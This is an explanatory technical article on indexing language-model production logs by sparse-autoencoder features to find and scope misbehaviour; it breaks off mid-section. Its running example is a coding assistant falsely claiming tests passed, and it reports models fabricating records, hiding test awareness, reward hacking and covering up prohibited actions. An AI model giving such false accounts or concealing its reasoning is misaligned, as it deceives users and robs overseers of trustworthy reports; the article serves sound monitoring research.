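# Searching production logs by internal concept to find and scope anomalous model behaviour

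## Production logs and the internal concepts used to search them

A company that offers a language model as a product usually keeps a production log, a stored record of what users, the model and its tools sent one another. A popular product's log grows far faster than anyone can read it. One way to search it is by concept rather than by word, using the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes the text.

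Suppose a user complains that a coding assistant said it had run the tests and they had passed, when it had run nothing. The team can look up that conversation in a minute. It is much harder to find out whether the same thing has happened once or a hundred thousand times, and whether it began with last week's model version or a year ago. Counting complaints won't settle this, because most users who receive such a false report don't know it is false.

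The unit of search is the trace, which is one logged conversation or agent run, with its turns, reasoning and tool calls in order. A trace from the coding assistant would hold the user's request, the model's written reasoning (if the company keeps it), each command the model issued and its output, and the final message. No single item contains the fault. The final message reads exactly like an honest one, but it is false because no test command comes before it in the trace.

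This example is invented, but closely similar cases have been documented. OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that the company uses to provoke misbehaviour in its models. Among other things, the agents got models to fabricate replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also keeps a fixed set of tests that check whether models conceal or misrepresent what stopped them from finishing a task.

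### Keywords, embeddings and judges

The obvious first step is to search the log for "ran the tests". This takes little effort and will probably find real cases, but it will miss messages that say "all green" or "verified locally", as well as those in Portuguese, and it will return many honest runs. A better query would also use the tool record to find traces whose final message mentions tests but which contain no test command. The team should try this, but someone will have to list every command that counts as running a test, including build scripts that run tests along the way, and every phrase that counts as reporting a test run.

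Dense embeddings avoid the problem of wording. A dense embedding is a vector that summarises a text for similarity search, and its individual dimensions have no readable meaning. Texts that say the same thing in different words get similar vectors, but the similarity mostly reflects topic. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched a collection for "model stuck in repetitive loop". The dense embedding returned a text *about* repetitive loops, which discussed corrupted memory. Their own method, which searches by internal concept, returned a text that was itself stuck in a loop, repeating the French for "of fear and". A team with the coding complaint would presumably have the same problem with dense embeddings and get many conversations about software testing.

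The third option is an LLM judge, a language model that the team asks to decide whether a text has a stated property. A judge can read the whole trace, including tool calls, and may well be the most accurate of the three on any single trace. But its cost grows with the volume of text. Ten million traces of 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) come to 50 billion tokens for one question, and the team pays for them again each time someone rewords the question. A judge's answers can also shift with the wording of its instructions. Jiang and colleagues give this sensitivity and the expense as reasons to look for another method, but they still use a judge to check what their cheaper method proposes, which involves far less text.

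### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for that token. Activations carry a lot of information about the text and about what the model is computing from it, but as lists of raw numbers "they are opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

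Each number in the list, or unit, helps represent several concepts, so a model can represent many more concepts than it has units. Researchers looked for a single concept per unit and didn't find it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide to the field, gives a simple example in which units 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

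A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites each activation as a few active features out of many thousands, where a feature is one dimension of the SAE's output. Write **x** for the activation, a vector of length d_model. The SAE first encodes it:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and multiplying it by x measures how far x points in each feature's direction. The vector b_enc shifts those scores and so works as a threshold. In the simplest design, σ sets every negative score to zero. The result, a, has d_SAE entries, and d_SAE is larger than d_model. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activation from a alone:

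x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each active feature adds its own column of W_dec, in proportion to its strength.

Training pushes x̂ towards x while adding a penalty for using features. The classic objective is to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty is what makes the thing useful. An SAE has more dimensions than it needs, so without a penalty it could copy every activation perfectly by smearing it across thousands of features, none of which would mean anything. With the penalty, it pays for each feature that it switches on, and the economical solution is to spend features on patterns that recur in the text. These patterns tend to be ones that a person can recognise, such as mentions of dogs. Nobody supplies a list of concepts in advance. (That the features come out readable is an empirical finding, and it holds for many features and not for others.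 Nothing in the objective mentions meaning.)

A toy version makes the arithmetic concrete. Let activations have two numbers and the SAE four features: "software testing" in the direction (1, 0), "finished action" in the direction (0, 1), "cooking" in (−1, 0) and "plans for later" in (0, −1). Every entry of b_enc is −0.1, the decoder uses the same four directions, and b_dec is zero. The sentence is "I ran the tests and they passed." With invented activations for four of its tokens, the encoder gives:

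| Token | Activation x | Software testing | Finished action | Cooking | Plans for later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ran | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| the | (0.05, 0.05) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tests | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| passed | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

For "passed", the testing score is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and the cooking score is −0.7 − 0.1 = −0.8, which σ turns into zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as (0.6, 0.8), slightly smaller than the true (0.7, 0.9). Four features fit into two dimensions here because cooking and software testing rarely occur at the same token.

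The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used is larger, with 65,536 features. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, trained it on activations from layer 50 of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, using a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations.

The features of a new SAE are only numbered, so each one needs a feature label, a short description usually written by a language model. Jiang and colleagues describe showing the language model ten random phrases on which the feature is active and ten on which it is not, then asking what the active ones have in common. For most of their work, they reused the 61,521 existing labels they found. About 4,000 features had no label, and they suggest this is because Goodfire had removed many of the harmful ones, which a safety team would have wanted.

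A label, then, is a guess based on about twenty phrases, and it can easily be too narrow or too neat. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that seemed to mean "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might be active on anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or on text with no logical connection to God. People searching by label should read some of the matching texts before trusting it.

### What the features of a false report look like

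If the SAE gets only the seven words of the toy sentence, its output is the same whether or not the tests ran, with "software testing" and "finished action" both active. A search for the two features together would find reports of finished testing in any wording, which a keyword search can't do, but a person or an LLM judge would still have to compare each report with the tool calls to check whether the tests ran.

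When the whole trace is the input, the activation at "passed" could differ between a trace with a test command and one without, because an activation depends on all the text before its token. A feature may or may not pick up that difference. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a small experiment on a related question. A user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The researchers ran an ordinary SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on this exchange. Its most active features were about arithmetic statements, digits and number systems. These fit the exchange but did not indicate that the answer was wrong, which is what an investigator would need to know. The most active feature in a second SAE, which they had trained on activations averaged over a whole turn, was related to incorrect answers in number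 puzzles. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and this is only one puzzle. Still, it suggests that a model's activations can contain information about an error even when the most active features of a token-by-token SAE don't reflect it.

The same post describes a more mundane difficulty with ordinary SAEs, which produce a separate set of active features for every token. If 50 features are active at each token, a turn of 2,000 tokens yields 100,000 entries, and Anthropic puts the total for even a short transcript at thousands to millions. Many of these features track syntax or the particular words the model used to express a decision, and the researchers call them "boring". Searching a log this way requires first reducing the entries to roughly one row per trace, and the choice of method matters a good deal.

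### Finding a behaviour and scoping it

The team handling the complaint has to find real examples of the behaviour and scope it, which means establishing how often it occurs, when it began, in which model versions and products it appears, and under what conditions. A tool can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other, though people tend to talk about them as one.

Suppose a log holds ten million traces. A concept search ranks them, a person reads the top 50, and 48 turn out to be false test reports. The search works well for finding cases, and the team can now study what they share and start on a fix. But the team can't tell whether the log contains 48 cases or 48,000, because nobody knows how many the search ranked too low for anyone to read. The missed cases may also differ from the hits, for example by using languages or phrasings that the feature barely responds to, so extrapolating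 from the hits doesn't help either.

Random sampling is a decent way to scope a common behaviour, but it is very unlikely to find a rare one. A team might have a careful judge review a random sample of 1,000 traces from a log of ten million. If the log contains 100,000 false reports, or one trace in a hundred, the sample should contain about ten, which gives the team a fair idea of the scale. If the log contains only one false report, the chance that the sample includes it is one in ten thousand.

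Developers' methods differ in similar ways. The agents that OpenAI sets to provoke misbehaviour can change the task, watch the response and try again, so they are well suited to finding failures that seldom appear in ordinary use. But their results don't show how often those failures occur in ordinary use, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a news report on OpenAI's post, notes. The number of failures they find also depends partly on the auditors' access and computing power. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property, need a behaviour that somebody has already found. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) claims efficient detection at scale for one such behaviour, cheating on the measure of success instead of doing the task.

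Monitoring real use gets closer to scoping a behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges that monitors miss cases and that a rare failure may take a long time to appear. Users and tasks also change, so if false test reports double after a new model version, the new version may be worse, or users may have started giving it longer tasks. OpenAI also monitors its own staff's use, but researchers' work may not resemble other people's.

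### Why developers want to look inside

These searches would not need activations if a model's written reasoning fully accounted for its output, because a judge could find the point at which the model skipped the tests by reading that reasoning. Developers have begun to say that they expect to be able to rely on written reasoning less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post of 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from long-term research towards safety work that is useful now or within 18 months. One reason is a concern that black-box methods, which use a model's outputs and written reasoning, will catch fewer problems as models do more of their computation without putting it into words. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning,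 and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He concludes that white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, has become more urgent.

Lindsey's other argument comes from past incidents. AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions their instructions prohibited. Investigations of such cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the context led to the decision, and he considers these natural questions for interpretability.

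The two findings that he cites show that models *can* do more without writing it down, and that monitoring written reasoning is getting harder. Neither measures how often misbehaviour in production has left no sign in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a gap between activations and words. They trained one model to turn an activation into a description in plain English, and a second to turn the description back into the activation, so that a description scores well if it lets the second model recover the original. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not write that it was one. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that, by this measure, recognition of the test exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while written recognition stayed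 near zero in most of them. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so a description could be fluent and wrong, which is why the researchers checked their cases with independent methods. The transcripts they studied came from evaluations rather than production logs.

This argument concerns the activations of the deployed model, the one that produced the logged outputs. Jiang and colleagues instead run a separate reader model over documents that any model may have written, and use the reader model's activations to describe the text. One reader model and one SAE can therefore serve every log, but the reader model has only the text to go on. If the deployed model registered that it had skipped the tests and kept this out of everything it wrote, the activations of Llama, the reader model, can at best reflect a good guess. This limitation matters less for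 the false test report, because the message and the missing command are both visible in the trace. To find what the deployed model computed but never wrote, a team has to save that model's activations at the time or rerun the same model over the complete trace. The company that holds the weights can do this, but a customer who uses the model through an API usually cannot.

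## Turning logs into a concept index

A concept index is a table that records which features were active in each trace and how strongly. To build one, a team runs a language model over its logged text, passes the activations through an SAE and compresses the output enough to search it. This takes a lot of computation, but only has to be done once. The team can then look up any concept in the index without running the model again.

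Jiang and colleagues published a simple version of such an index. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model and Goodfire's SAE for layer 50 to turn each text into one row of 65,536 feature strengths. Their texts came from public datasets and responses they had generated themselves, all under 2,048 tokens because Goodfire's service accepted nothing longer. Production logs are messier, and some problems arise before any model runs.

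### Selecting and splitting the text

Braintrust sells tools for logging and analysing AI applications. A single production trace it receives can contain millions of tokens of conversation history, tool calls, reasoning, retrieved documents and application state, and may keep changing after the run seems to have ended (Goyal, 2026, *How we made continuous trace intelligence possible at scale*).

Much of that bulk can be repetition. An agent usually resends the whole history to the model at every call, so if each of 50 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the run contains 50,000 tokens of distinct text, but a log that keeps every call in full holds 1,275,000. Braintrust's software removes duplicate messages across steps, drops steps where a scoring tool graded the output, and cuts the remaining text at 128,000 tokens. Without this deduplication, a team would count the first message in this run 50 times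 and the last one once, so its total for any feature would depend heavily on how early in the run the feature appeared.

The team also has to record who wrote each token. If a user pastes in an article about coding assistants that lie about tests, features for that concept may become active although the model has done nothing wrong. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied similarly mixed text from an agent learning to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game based on negotiation. They ran a reader model over the whole trace but counted only the features active on the agent's own tokens, leaving out the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), game updates and tool responses. For a production log, the team should probably keep all the tokens and tag each with its author, since some searches are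 about what users attempt. The same record should include the date, model version and product, which the team will need to establish when a behaviour began and where it occurred.

Traces that are too long for the reader model need splitting. The Diplomacy traces were about 50,000 tokens long, and Yan and colleagues cut them into windows of 1,024 tokens, each starting 512 tokens after the one before. The overlap gives every token beyond the first 512 at least 512 tokens of preceding context in some window, but it also means the model reads nearly every token twice.

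This is fine for some behaviours, such as an agent switching language mid-sentence, which happens within one window. The coding assistant's false test report is harder to check, because a test command could have come anywhere earlier in the trace. If the claim comes at token 40,000, the window around it holds at most the last thousand tokens, and the model reading that window can't distinguish an honest report from a false one. A team with its own hardware can feed the model much longer stretches. But an SAE trained on short chats may behave differently deep inside a long trace, so the team would need to test it there before relying on it.

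### From activations to one row per trace

The model only has to read the text, which takes less GPU time than generating it. It can process all the tokens of a window in parallel and stop at the layer the SAE needs. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so stopping at layer 50 saves over a third of the work. The choice of layer is based mostly on precedent. Yan and colleagues used the middle layer of their reader model because earlier research had found the most meaningful features there.

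Next, the SAE encodes each activation, and the team usually discards all but the strongest features. The Diplomacy study kept up to 100 per token, out of about 262,000 in its SAE, and still ended up with 6 billion values. Nobody wants to search that directly, so the team pools over tokens, which means combining a feature's strengths across a whole text into one number. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum. If a(t, i) is the strength of feature i at token t, the row for the text contains

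v(i) = max over t of a(t, i)

The four tokens of the earlier toy example ("ran", "the", "tests", "passed") show what this and the obvious alternatives give:

| Pooling | Software testing | Finished action | What happens as traces get longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 0.8 | 0.8 | Each extra token is another chance of a stray high value |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.5 | Grows roughly in proportion to length |
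| Mean | 0.4 | 0.375 | A brief event fades towards zero |
| Count of active tokens | 3 | 3 | Grows roughly in proportion to length |

All four discard position. A row in which both features are strong could come from a sentence about finished tests, or from a trace that mentions testing at the start and finishes something unrelated 30,000 tokens later. This is one reason to keep a pointer from each pooled value to the token where it peaked.

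Little evidence shows which pooling method is best. Jiang and colleagues list their feature aggregation method among the choices that others could refine and benchmark better. Yan and colleagues computed four versions (maximum, mean, sum, and whether the feature was active at all), paired each with two measures of correlation with training time, and kept all eight combinations because they turned up different features.

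Deciding whether a feature is present in a text requires a threshold. When Jiang and colleagues compare how often a feature occurs in two datasets, they count it as present in a text if it is active on at least one token, at any strength above zero. A stricter team could set a cutoff for each feature by running the SAE on text known not to contain the concept and measuring how strongly the feature still activates. A higher cutoff misses some real cases where the feature is only weakly active. It makes sense to store the activation strengths and apply the cutoff at search time, since people will want to change it.

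The index also needs labels, which can be stored in a separate table keyed by feature number so that a corrected label applies to every old row. When Jiang and colleagues relabel a feature, they mark the tokens on which it is active and tell the labelling model to also read the words before the marks, because the pattern often begins there. Yan and colleagues add a rating from 1 to 5 for how useful the concept is for understanding the agent, and two more for how coherent the active tokens and their contexts are. They drop features that score below 3 for usefulness and have a language model group the rest into broader concepts, because there are hundreds of thousands of labels, too many to review by hand.

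In Jiang and colleagues' retrieval tests, new labels helped most on datasets that resembled the text given to the labelling model. So a team would ideally label from its own log, which means passing users' words to another model.

### How much storage it takes

Suppose the logs hold a million traces of 2,000 tokens each, or two billion tokens. Assume each activation has 8,192 numbers, as in Llama 3.3 70B, and each number takes two bytes. Assume also that each stored feature takes six bytes, four for its ID and two for its strength.

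| What the team keeps | Calculation | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw activations from one layer | 2 billion tokens × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 33 TB |
| 64 active features per token | 2 billion tokens × 64 × 6 bytes | 0.77 TB |
| 2,000 pooled features per trace | 1 million traces × 2,000 × 6 bytes | 12 GB |

The last version fits in a laptop's memory, while the first needs a rack of disks per layer for every million traces. Running the text through the model is less demanding by comparison. Processing two billion tokens through the first 50 layers of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.75 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, at roughly two per parameter per token. A chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take about five days, and the work is easy to split among many chips.

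What the team deletes limits what it can do afterwards. With only pooled rows, it can't try a different kind of pooling, or highlight the tokens that made a trace match. With per-token features it can do both, but it can't apply a better SAE or a new probe, because those need the raw activations. Most teams would probably keep the 0.77 TB for a while, keep the 12 GB for longer, and rerun the model on a subset when they need the raw numbers. (Rerunning requires the text, of course, and the text may be gone by then.)

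An unfiltered index is also unselective. If each row contains 2,000 of the SAE's 65,536 features, an average feature appears in about 3% of the million traces, or 30,000. Some concepts are that common, but for a rare misbehaviour most of those hits would be noise. Longer traces make this much worse.

### Why long traces break simple pooling

Suppose a feature misfires at random once per 100,000 tokens, which would be an excellent record. The chance that a trace of n tokens contains at least one misfire is

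1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

This comes to 1% for a chat of 1,000 tokens, 39% for a trace of 50,000 tokens (the length of a Diplomacy game), and 86% for an agent trace of 200,000 tokens.

Now take a log with 900,000 such chats and 100,000 such agent traces, and assume that the behaviour never occurs in any of them. An index that uses the maximum and counts any activation as a hit will flag about 9,000 chats and 86,000 agent traces. It would be easy to read this as a finding about agents. The feature has exactly the same error rate in both products, and the whole difference comes from length. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping every text under 2,048 tokens, and their results therefore don't tell us how well max-pooling holds up on long agent runs. (Real misfires aren't random, either. They tend to bunch in particular kinds of text, which would flag fewer traces but with several misfires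 in each.)

A higher cutoff reduces false flags. If only one misfire in ten is strong enough to pass it, the share of agent traces flagged falls from 86% to 18%. Requiring a minimum number of active tokens reduces them further. A 200,000-token trace contains two misfires on average, so if the team requires at least five active tokens, about 5% of clean agent traces are still flagged. But a real case may also be brief. A false test report can be seven words long, and a rule that requires many active tokens will miss it. Dividing the count by the length of the trace makes this problem worse, since seven words are a tiny share of 200,000 tokens.

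Pooling separately over each turn is usually a better start. If the agent trace consists of 200 turns of 1,000 tokens, each turn has a 1% chance of a false hit, the same as a chat of that length. The whole trace still has an 86% chance of containing at least one false hit, but a reviewer only has to check about two turns instead of 200,000 tokens. The team can also compare turns of similar length across products. However, the index needs 200 rows for the trace instead of one.

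### SAEs for turns and chunks

Pooling after the fact leaves the features themselves as they were, and many of those respond to single words or bits of syntax. Another approach is to average first and train the SAE on the averages. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give the full account of the whole-turn SAE from the earlier number puzzle. For a turn T with |T| tokens, they compute the mean activation

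x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ x(t)

and train an otherwise ordinary SAE to rebuild x̄. The reasoning is that details of the current word change from token to token and largely cancel out in the average, while the topic, the style and the kind of answer persist through the turn and survive. Each turn then has a fixed budget of about 128 active features, however long it is.

An SAE trained on single tokens reconstructs turn averages poorly, so averages need their own SAE. When Der and colleagues fed turn averages to a single-token SAE, its reconstruction error was 0.355 of the activation's squared size, against 0.097 for the SAE trained on averages. Training the new SAE took only about an hour and a half on four GPUs, with some 1.6 million turns of public chatbot conversation processed by a seven-billion-parameter model.

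Whether turn-averaged features are better depends on the job. In one test, a language model got the list of feature labels for a turn and had to pick that turn out of ten candidates. Single-token features pooled by maximum led to the right turn 95.0% of the time, and turn-averaged features only 73.9%. In another, the judge compared two lists of labels and chose the one that described the turn more completely, and here the turn-averaged features beat the max-pooled ones in 79.7% of direct comparisons. The max-pooled list is full of distinctive details that identify a text, and the turn-averaged list covers more of what kind of text it is. (The researchers also tried to get both from one SAE, with half its features reserved for averages. It came last in three of their four tests.)

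For a log, this suggests using turn averages for questions like "does this response have a hostile tone?" and single-token features for finding a brief event in a long turn. A 20-token false claim in a 2,000-token turn contributes only 1% of the average. Der and colleagues applied their SAE to documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, treating each as one span, and it picked out subjects such as macroeconomics and computer graphics that the single-token features missed. But those subjects run through a whole document, so the result is little evidence of whether a single bad act would be detectable after averaging.

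Indexing logs in chunks of fixed size is a compromise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on the mean activation of passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They illustrate the problem with single tokens using backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. The word "wait" is an unreliable sign of backtracking, because a model can backtrack without it ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another") or use it for something else ("Please wait by the entrance"). When they rewrote passages to keep the reasoning but remove the telltale words, the backtracking feature in an SAE trained to reconstruct a chunk's own average activation still recognised 66% of them, against under 5% for the corresponding features in two single-token SAEs.

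That large gap matters for logs because the point of searching them by concept is to catch cases whose wording nobody anticipated. On the original passages, with the telltale words left in, one of the single-token SAEs had the highest recall, though. Wang and colleagues also trained a version to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk from the same document, which favours features that capture what the two passages share. Given a passage, this version ranked its neighbour among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time even though the two had few words in common, compared with 64.1% for the best single-token SAE. These results all come from public text and a base model with nine billion parameters. Nobody knows yet how far the gains carry over to tool calls and logs of terminal output, which look very different from news articles.

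With 128-token chunks and 128 features per chunk, a 2,000-token trace takes about 2,000 entries. That is 12 GB per million traces, the same as the pooled version above, but the index also records roughly where in the trace each concept occurred.

Braintrust avoids the length problem differently, without any internal concepts. Its software uses a small language model to summarise each trace in a sentence or two along one chosen dimension, such as the user's task or any issues that arose, and then makes a dense embedding of the summary. The summaries are all about the same length, however long the traces are. Goyal says that summarising takes around ten seconds per trace, and that later assigning the trace to a known group takes about a tenth of a second. This is the vendor's account of its own product, but the design is sensible. Its limit is that the summary will be wrong if the small model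 repeats an agent's false claim, for example that the tests passed.

### The deployed model's activations or a reader's

These steps work equally well on activations from either the deployed model or a reader model, but the choice determines what kinds of question the index can be used to answer.

Two versions of the coding assistant could produce identical traces, including the false claim that the tests passed, while their activations differ. In version A, the activations at "passed" represent the fact that no tests ran. In version B, that information is missing from the activations. Version A's claim is something like a lie and version B's is a mistake, so the developer probably needs a different fix for each. The reader model produces the same row for both because it receives the same text. A better reader or a better SAE won't change that, because the difference lies in the deployed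 model's weights, which the reader doesn't have. An index of the deployed model's activations can, at least in principle, distinguish A from B if the SAE has a feature for the relevant concept.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed Claude's activations to find when it recognised a test without writing that it had. But they used generated descriptions instead of SAE features, so we don't yet know how often a feature index over ordinary traffic would find anything similar.

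A developer that saves its model's activations while the model serves users doesn't need to run the model a second time. It can also encode and pool the activations immediately, so that it writes only a small row to disk. But live capture covers only the layers the developer chose in advance, and only from the day it turned capture on. If a complaint in October concerns a behaviour that may have begun in March, live capture that started in September will have no data for the first six months.

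The alternative is to recompute the activations. For a fixed set of weights, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a developer that has kept both the weights and the text can run the model again and get the same activations, apart from small numerical differences between hardware or software set-ups. The stored text has to include everything the model received, in order, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any reasoning hidden from the user. The weights have to be from the exact version that served the request. Deduplication can introduce errors if the agent's software shortened the history between calls, because merging those calls into one trace produces a text the model never received, and running the model on it won't reproduce the original activations.

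The index also needs an SAE for each model and layer. When a new version ships, its activations differ, and the developer may have to train a new SAE whose feature numbers don't correspond to the old ones. This makes it harder to tell whether a behaviour became more common after the update, since the counts before and after it come from different SAEs.

A reader model stays fixed, so a team can use it to index every version of its own model, and other companies' models, in the same way. Yan and colleagues used Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to index the traces of an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. A reader index is probably better for counting how often something visible in the text occurs in each version, but a team needs the deployed model's own activations to investigate what lay behind a particular output. A company with the budget for both might use the reader to find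 suspicious traces, then recompute the deployed model's activations only for those.

### Models with the concepts built in

The methods above add an SAE to a model that was not trained with one in mind. Guide Labs, a start-up, instead built named concepts into the structure of Steerling-8B, a language model of about eight billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that the model splits its internal state into about 33,000 known concepts, which the company supervised during training, about 100,000 that the model discovered on its own, and a residual for everything else. The final prediction step is linear in the sum of these parts, so each output divides exactly into contributions from individual concepts, according to the company's research web page *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. To supervise the known concepts,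 the company cut documents into chunks, tagged them, merged the tags into a library of concepts and trained a separate model to apply the library at scale.

This would spare a team building an index from training an SAE and from much of the labelling. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), in which outside researchers use the model, reports 33,732 supervised concepts, each of which gets an activation on every pass over a text. These activations are never exactly zero, so the team would still have to choose cutoffs. It would also have to interpret the discovered concepts, which Guide Labs does by looking at the vocabulary words each one points towards.

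The performance figures come from the company. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84% of the model's output on held-out text runs through concepts, and that the model detects known concepts with 96.2% AUC. AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so a detector with this score can still produce many false hits when the concept is rare. As for the loss of ability, the research paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), puts the model within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

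The advantage over an SAE is greatest when Steerling is the deployed model, because the indexed concepts are then ones the output passed through. When Steerling reads another model's log, it is one more reader model, and like the others it can't detect what that model left unwritten. Few companies will replace their main model with an eight-billion-parameter one to make its logs easier to search. In June 2026 Guide Labs opened Clarity, an invitation-only chat platform that runs on Steerling. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a panel that lists the most common concepts in a conversation, and clicking on a passage shows the concepts behind it. Users inspect one chat at a time this way, though the same data could presumably fill an index.

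### Who can build an index

The developer of a closed model can index the deployed model's activations because it has both the weights and the logs. So can a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, and it may find a public SAE for that model, such as those Google has released for Gemma. API customers of a closed model can only build a reader index, and that index will be based on a partial record if the provider withholds some of the model's reasoning.

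Whoever holds the weights can search only the text that still exists. If a company deletes traces after some number of days, it can't recompute activations for anything older, and investigators may be able to say only that a behaviour started before their records begin. Retention periods differ between providers, between a provider's consumer and business products, and between contracts, and companies revise them. A team planning an index should therefore rely on the provider's current terms and its own signed agreement, not on a figure in a blog post or report.

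The company could easily store the pooled rows after deleting the text, since they take up only 12 kilobytes per trace in the illustration above. But it may not be allowed to, because a row that lists a user's illness, religion and legal troubles as active features is still information about that user. According to Goyal, Braintrust stores its embeddings alongside the trace and deletes them on the project's retention schedule. A concept index could follow the same rule, so that each row is deleted when its trace is.

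Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores none of their prompts or outputs, so their traffic can't enter an index built from stored text. The provider could compute features live and store only those, but these customers would have good reason to object, and their contracts may well forbid it. These customers are likely to include hospitals, banks and law firms, whose tasks differ from other customers', so a behaviour that occurs mainly in their work could be nearly absent from the index.

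Privacy rules also govern which people and models may read the remaining traces. A concept search can reduce human reading, since a reviewer opens the fifty best matches instead of reading through thousands of private conversations. But the reader model still reads every trace, the labelling model reads sample phrases, and a judge model may read the matches. If any of these models runs on another company's servers, that company receives user data. Braintrust removes attachments and sends the trace text to a hosting company, Baseten, which, according to Goyal, keeps neither the inputs nor the outputs. It does this even for customers who store their traces on their own infrastructure, unless they turn the feature off. A team that can't accept such a transfer can run an open reader model on its own machines and label the features from public text, though those labels may fit its log less well.

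## Searching for a behaviour already suspected

A team that suspects a behaviour usually begins with a sentence describing it, such as "the assistant says the tests passed, but it never ran them". An LLM judge could read the whole log and compare each trace with that sentence, but it takes less compute to score each trace with a formula that uses its stored features or activations. The team can build this formula from the sentence alone, or learn it from examples if it has any.

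### Matching the description to feature labels

With no examples, the team can search the feature labels. Jiang and colleagues make a dense embedding of the query and of every label, and take the features whose labels are most similar to the query. As an optional extra step, a language model discards irrelevant features and ranks the rest. The score of a text d is then a weighted sum:

score(d) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(d)

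Here vᵢ(d) is the pooled strength of feature i in the text, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. A standard choice is to make wᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is the similarity between the feature's label and the query, and T is a temperature setting that controls how evenly the weights are spread. If two labels have similarities of 0.8 and 0.7, the better match gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other at T = 0.01, so the search depends almost entirely on one feature. At T = 0.2, it gets only 1.6 times the weight.

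Jiang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 1.5, and the lowest did badly on every dataset. They attribute this to labels that are imprecise and much narrower than the queries, so several features have to be combined to cover one idea.

For the false test report, the query would probably match the features "software testing" and "finished action" from the earlier toy example. Suppose they get equal weight, and the index also has a feature for the results that a test run prints. Three invented traces might score like this:

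| Trace | Software testing (assistant's text) | Finished action (assistant's text) | Test results (tool output) | Weighted sum of the first two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Honest report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Advice on writing tests | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.85 |

The advice ranks first although it contains no report, because in a weighted sum one very strong feature can make up for a weak one. If the team scores each trace by the smaller of the two strengths instead, the advice drops to 0.1. The false and honest reports still tie, and adding more features about testing won't separate them. To do that, the team has to keep only traces in which the "test results" feature is inactive in the tool output, which is possible only if the index records the source of each token.

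Jiang and colleagues tested neither of these changes, and the filter has an obvious hole. An agent might run the tests, see three of them fail and report that all passed. The filter would discard that trace, which the team would surely want to see. (The original sentence has the same hole, since it says the tests never ran. People often find out what they meant by a behaviour only after reading some results.)

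### How well label matching works

To test their method, Jiang and colleagues collected six sets of 10,000 public texts each: users' prompts to chatbots, chatbot responses, reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-R1, documents from a large mixed collection called the Pile, biology abstracts, and short stories from Reddit. For each set, they wrote 30 to 50 queries about properties of the text. For example, they searched the responses for warnings to consult a professional, and the reasoning traces for places where the model writes that it lacks information. An LLM judge decided which texts had each property.

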